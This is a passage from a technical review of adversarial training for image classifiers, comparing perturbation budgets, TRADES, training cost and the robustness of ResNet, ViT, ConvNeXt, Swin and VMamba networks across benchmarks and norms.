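With a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the attacker can turn each 0.02 into −0.011. Any weight on the faint values then raises the training loss, so adversarial training removes that weight. The network becomes more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. At 4/255 the faint values keep their sign, so training need not remove the weight on them.

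Real networks show a similar shift away from faint detail. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) removed the high frequencies from images and gradually restored them. Adversarially trained networks regained most of their accuracy from the low frequencies, while normally trained networks needed more of the high frequencies.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained a ConvNeXt-B with a modified input layer at 4/255 and attacked it with AutoAttack at several budgets. Accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered images, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. By linear interpolation, the median minimum perturbation for correctly classified images was about 6.9 pixel levels. For the ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-B in Malik and colleagues' tests, the median was below one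 level.

### TRADES and its weight β

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the training loss into two parts:

J(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first part is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that changes the probabilities most, without using the label.

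Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The ordinary loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence term. Madry's objective uses only the loss on the perturbed image, which is 0.51.

At β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. Raising β puts more weight on keeping predictions stable and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, so a very large β can favour a stable but useless classifier.

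### What it costs

An attack with K steps takes K forward and backward passes, and updating the weights takes one more. Each epoch therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues use the same conversion when they equate 50 epochs of two-step training with 75 epochs of one-step training. Their 300-epoch runs with two attack steps took about as much computation as 900 ordinary epochs, and the whole study took around 20,000 GPU hours.

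Using more attack steps during training improved robust accuracy only slightly. On a small ConvNeXt, going from one step to two raised it from 46.4% to 47.5%. In a longer run, going from two to three raised it from 49.5% to 50.2%. "Free" adversarial training reduces computation in another way, by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and repeating every batch several times.

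*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images across 186 defended networks from RobustBench. The table compares these networks with ordinarily trained ones. The same-architecture figures include only exact matches, because the wider comparison substitutes a related architecture for about half of the networks.

| Dataset and budget | Defended networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean loss against same architecture | Mean loss against best published network |
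|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.9 points (41 matches) | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 4.0 points (9 matches) | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 14.0 points (10 matches) | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points (30 matches) | 17.9 points |

The fourth column gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training than the last column, which also reflects differences in design, size and data. The estimate is still imprecise because the ImageNet baselines use the original published training recipes. Newer recipes would raise the baseline accuracy and widen the gap.

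Liu and colleagues list ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eleven ImageNet designs in their ARES benchmark. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 to 11.4 points for convolutional networks and Swin, but by only 4.2 for ViT-S and 2.4 for ViT-B. However, their ordinary ViT-B reached only 75.8%, while the same design reached 84.6% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Against that baseline, the loss would be 11.2 points, so these results don't show that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less for plain transformers.

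Accuracy on other kinds of images can fall much further. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy dropped from 36.6% to 12.2% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, though it rose from 51.3% to 56.8% on drawings, cartoons and other renditions.

### Architectures after adversarial training

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses four networks from ARES, all trained with three-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives their accuracy on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at that budget. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies.

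| Network | Parameters | Unaltered | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22% |

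The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101, are 18 points apart, far more than the 2 points between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. ResNet-101's last place cannot be attributed to its architecture alone, because it is also the smallest of the four models and was trained for less time, with SGD. The other three were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger image augmentation.

ARES also includes smaller versions of the newer designs. The table shows their accuracy under AutoAttack.

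| Design | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 54.3% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin | 55.6% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| ViT | 43.7% | 49.7% | – |

Whether adversarial training works better on transformers or convolutional networks depends on the models compared. Liu and colleagues conclude that it works much better on transformers, which is true of Swin compared with ResNet. At the base size, however, ConvNeXt beats ViT by 7 percentage points, and Swin beats ConvNeXt by only five images out of 1,000. When Singh and colleagues tested the base Swin and ConvNeXt networks on 5,000 images, accuracy under attack was 56.2% for Swin-B and 55.8% for ConvNeXt-B.

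### Changing one thing at a time

Singh and colleagues trained three designs of similar size, building up the training recipe in four stages. The first stage starts from random weights and uses only random cropping. The second starts from a network already trained on unaltered ImageNet images. The third adds heavy augmentation, which blends, recolours and partly erases the training images. The fourth extends adversarial training from 50 to 300 passes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

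| Network | Basic | + pretraining | + heavy augmentation | + 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

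The full recipe adds 11.5 to 13.7 points to each network, more than the widest gap between networks in any column, which is 9 points. The recipe also changes the ranking. Among the networks with a convolutional stem, ViT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points after the second stage but trails it by 3.5 after the third.

Isotropic ConvNeXt has the same layout as a ViT, with 16×16 patches and identical blocks that never lower the resolution, but it uses convolution instead of attention. With the full recipe, the two are almost equal at 44.2% and 44.0%. With a convolutional stem, the ViT leads by 2.2 points. Attention therefore changed the result by about zero to two points here. The standard ConvNeXt-T, which lowers the resolution in stages, beats the isotropic version by 4.4 points, but it also has more parameters (28.6 million versus 22.3 million), so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

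**Patch embedding.** A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with several small, overlapping filters instead of cutting it into separate patches. It adds 3.3% to the parameters of ViT-S and 0.1% to those of ConvNeXt-T. The first column gives the cleanest comparison, because in later stages the networks with the new stem had additional ordinary training. In that column, the stem added 2.6 points to ViT-S, 1.8 to the isotropic network and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T. These gains do not fit well with the view of Liu and colleagues that cutting the input into patches helps make modern designs robust.

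**Depth and width.** ConvNeXt-S differs from ConvNeXt-T mainly in having 18 more blocks. With heavy augmentation and 50 passes, robust accuracy was 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T and 52.3% for ConvNeXt-S. ConvNeXt-B, which is as deep as ConvNeXt-S but has wider layers, reached 54.3%. Width helped more in smaller networks. Widening ViT-S from 384 to 512 features per patch raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 47.2%, and widening to 768 raised it to 50.0%. In ARES, tripling the depth of ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy from 34.1% to 46.7%. Wide-ResNet-50 reached 39.3%, although it has more parameters than the deepest ResNet.

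**Activation function.** ResNets normally use ReLU, while ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt use GELU, so comparing a ResNet with any of the other three also changes the activation function. Singh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which smooth activation functions such as GELU improved robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. GELU's slope changes gradually, whereas ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1, and the gradual change may give the attack more useful gradients during training.

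**Pretraining and extra data.** Starting from an ordinarily trained network added 4.5 to 9.9 points in the 50-pass runs, without any images beyond ImageNet. Starting from a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did not help further. In ARES, ImageNet-21K pretraining also made almost no difference to Swin-B after 300 passes (57.4% compared with 57.3%), but the pretrained network reached a similar level by the hundredth pass. Pretraining seems mainly to save time. But starting ViT-B from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

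**Augmentation and regularisation.** Liu and colleagues added training techniques to Swin-S one by one, starting from 48.7%. Random image transformations added 1.0 point, Mixup (which blends two images and their labels) added 5.2, softening the labels added 0.5, and averaging the weights over time added 0.2. A strong penalty on large weights lowered the result by 1.7 points. On this network, Mixup alone made more difference than the choice between Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S.

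Image resolution at test time also affects robust accuracy. When Singh and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt-B on 256×256 images instead of the 224×224 images it had trained on, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Larger images give an L∞ attacker more pixels to change, but at small perturbation budgets the improvement in ordinary accuracy outweighed this. At 8/255, however, robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower with 320×320 images than with 224×224 images.

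### The RobustBench leaders

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to track progress, so its entries differ in size, data and training as well as architecture. In the snapshot Bunzel used, which covers networks published up to 2024, the CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 is a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, an attack success rate of about 20%. Judging by its layer sizes, it has about 366 million parameters, for images of 32×32 pixels. Size may not be a leader's only advantage, because published work on CIFAR-10 has also improved robustness by adding synthetic images, or images labelled by another network, to the training data.

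The newer architectures do not reach that level when they are pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned two adversarially trained ConvNeXts and compared them with XCiT, a transformer that another group had trained and fine-tuned the same way. Under attack at 8/255, the smaller ConvNeXt was 56.0% accurate and the smaller XCiT 56.1%. The larger ConvNeXt was 58.2% accurate and the larger XCiT 57.6%.

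On ImageNet, ConvNeXt and Swin have replaced ResNets near the top of the robustness rankings. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists the 24 highest-ranked networks in February 2025. They include the large and base versions of ConvNeXt and Swin, plus three networks built on the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L checkpoints. Because several high positions can come from one group's training runs, counting how often each architecture appears near the top is a poor way to compare them.

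### VMamba, Swin and ViT after fine-tuning

Malik and colleagues fine-tuned tiny versions of VMamba, Swin and ViT, which had already had ordinary ImageNet training, using TRADES at 8/255 with several values of β. They then attacked the models with 100 steps of PGD at the same budget. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, VMamba had the best clean and robust accuracy, Swin followed closely, and ViT came last. On CIFAR-10, ViT did better than VMamba.

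They point to resolution as the reason for the reversal. The CIFAR-10 images were 32×32 and the Imagenette images 224×224, so the networks had far fewer patches on CIFAR-10. But Imagenette's classes come from ImageNet, so all three networks had already learned them, and VMamba may have kept more of that knowledge. Repeating the Imagenette experiment at 32×32 would separate the two explanations. Network size cannot explain the reversal, since the tiny ViT is by far the smallest of the three and still did best on CIFAR-10.

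PGD may also have overstated the robustness of some of these networks more than others. When Qi and colleagues adversarially trained state space models that read CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel, AutoAttack produced a different ranking from PGD.

### Another norm or another budget

L∞ training at 4/255 prepares a network for small changes to many pixels. An L2 attack of length 2 can instead change 400 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by 0.1 each, which is more than six times the training limit. To keep every change within 4/255, the attack would have to spread over at least 16,300 values. In the margin formula, L∞ training limits the L1 norm of the gradient relative to the margin, but the L2 norm can still vary widely.

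All the networks in the table trained only on L∞ perturbations, and Singh and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack in three norms. Yutong Bai and colleagues trained the first two networks under similar settings.

| Network | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Bai and colleagues) | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S (Bai and colleagues) | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
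| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Comparing adversarially trained ResNet, ViT and ConvNeXt models only in L∞ would miss the largest differences between them. ResNet-50 and ViT-S differ by one point in L∞, the norm they were trained on, but by 23 points in L2. At the base size, ConvNeXt leads ViT by 1.5 points in L∞, but ViT leads by 7.2 in L2 and 8.7 in L1.

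The input layer accounts for part of this. On ConvNeXt-T, the convolutional stem raised accuracy by about one point in L∞ and ten in each of the other norms. The size of the first filter seems to matter. In a shorter experiment, shrinking it from 7×7 to 3×3 raised L2 accuracy from 38.8% to 47.8%, while L∞ accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues do not establish why. The stem helps less in larger networks. On ConvNeXt-B it added only 1.5 points in L2, and on ViT-B it lowered L1 accuracy by 1.9 points.

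Robustness at one perturbation budget may not carry over to another budget in the same norm. ARES includes two ResNet-152s, one trained at 4/255 and the other at 16/255. The second also has extra layers meant to remove noise from its features. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the first had 46.7% accuracy and the second 41.0%, but at 8/255 the second was more accurate. The ranking also reverses in the 101-value example. Training at a large budget discards features that an attacker with a small budget could not have reversed.

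*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that the perturbation budget also changes what a transformer learns. The paper analyses a network with one attention layer and a fixed output layer. In each image, one patch contains a signal of length ‖μ‖, which is the same for every image in the class, and the other patches contain only random noise. If the perturbation of each patch is small compared with ‖μ‖, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. If it is larger but still below ‖μ‖, attention keeps weighting all patches almost equally, and the network behaves like a linear classifier. In both cases, the network can fit the training data perfectly and still generalise if the signal is strong enough.

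The proof requires vectors with far more dimensions than those in real networks. For 1,000 training images and a target loss of 0.1, the attention head needs at least 100 million dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, while each head in ViT-B has 64. Real images also differ from those in the proof because objects move between patches and vary within a class. The result gives a reason to check whether attention stays uniform in transformers trained at large budgets, but it cannot predict their robust accuracy or how they compare with convolutional networks.

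### Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training also changes how perturbations computed on one network affect other networks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assembled ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. For their main transfer test, they computed perturbations on both versions of four small networks and applied them to both versions of eight larger ones. The attack used momentum and gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the original, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images.

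| Surrogate's training | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates worked better by 6 points on ordinary targets and by 35 points on adversarially trained ones. This is likely because adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same robust features. A perturbation has to alter those features to fool the surrogate, and altering them fools the target as well.

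Awad and colleagues also infer that adversarially trained targets are especially fragile to such attacks, because their accuracy of 13.16% is lower than 26.58%. This comparison is weaker because the figures are accuracies rather than success rates, and adversarially trained networks usually start with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The perturbation budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet.

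Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks whether the surrogate and target came from the same architecture family or different ones. When both were adversarially trained, the target's average accuracy under attack was 9.02% between convolutional networks and 11.95% between transformers. A transfer test that uses only ordinary surrogates can therefore make an adversarially trained network of either kind look much harder to fool than it is.
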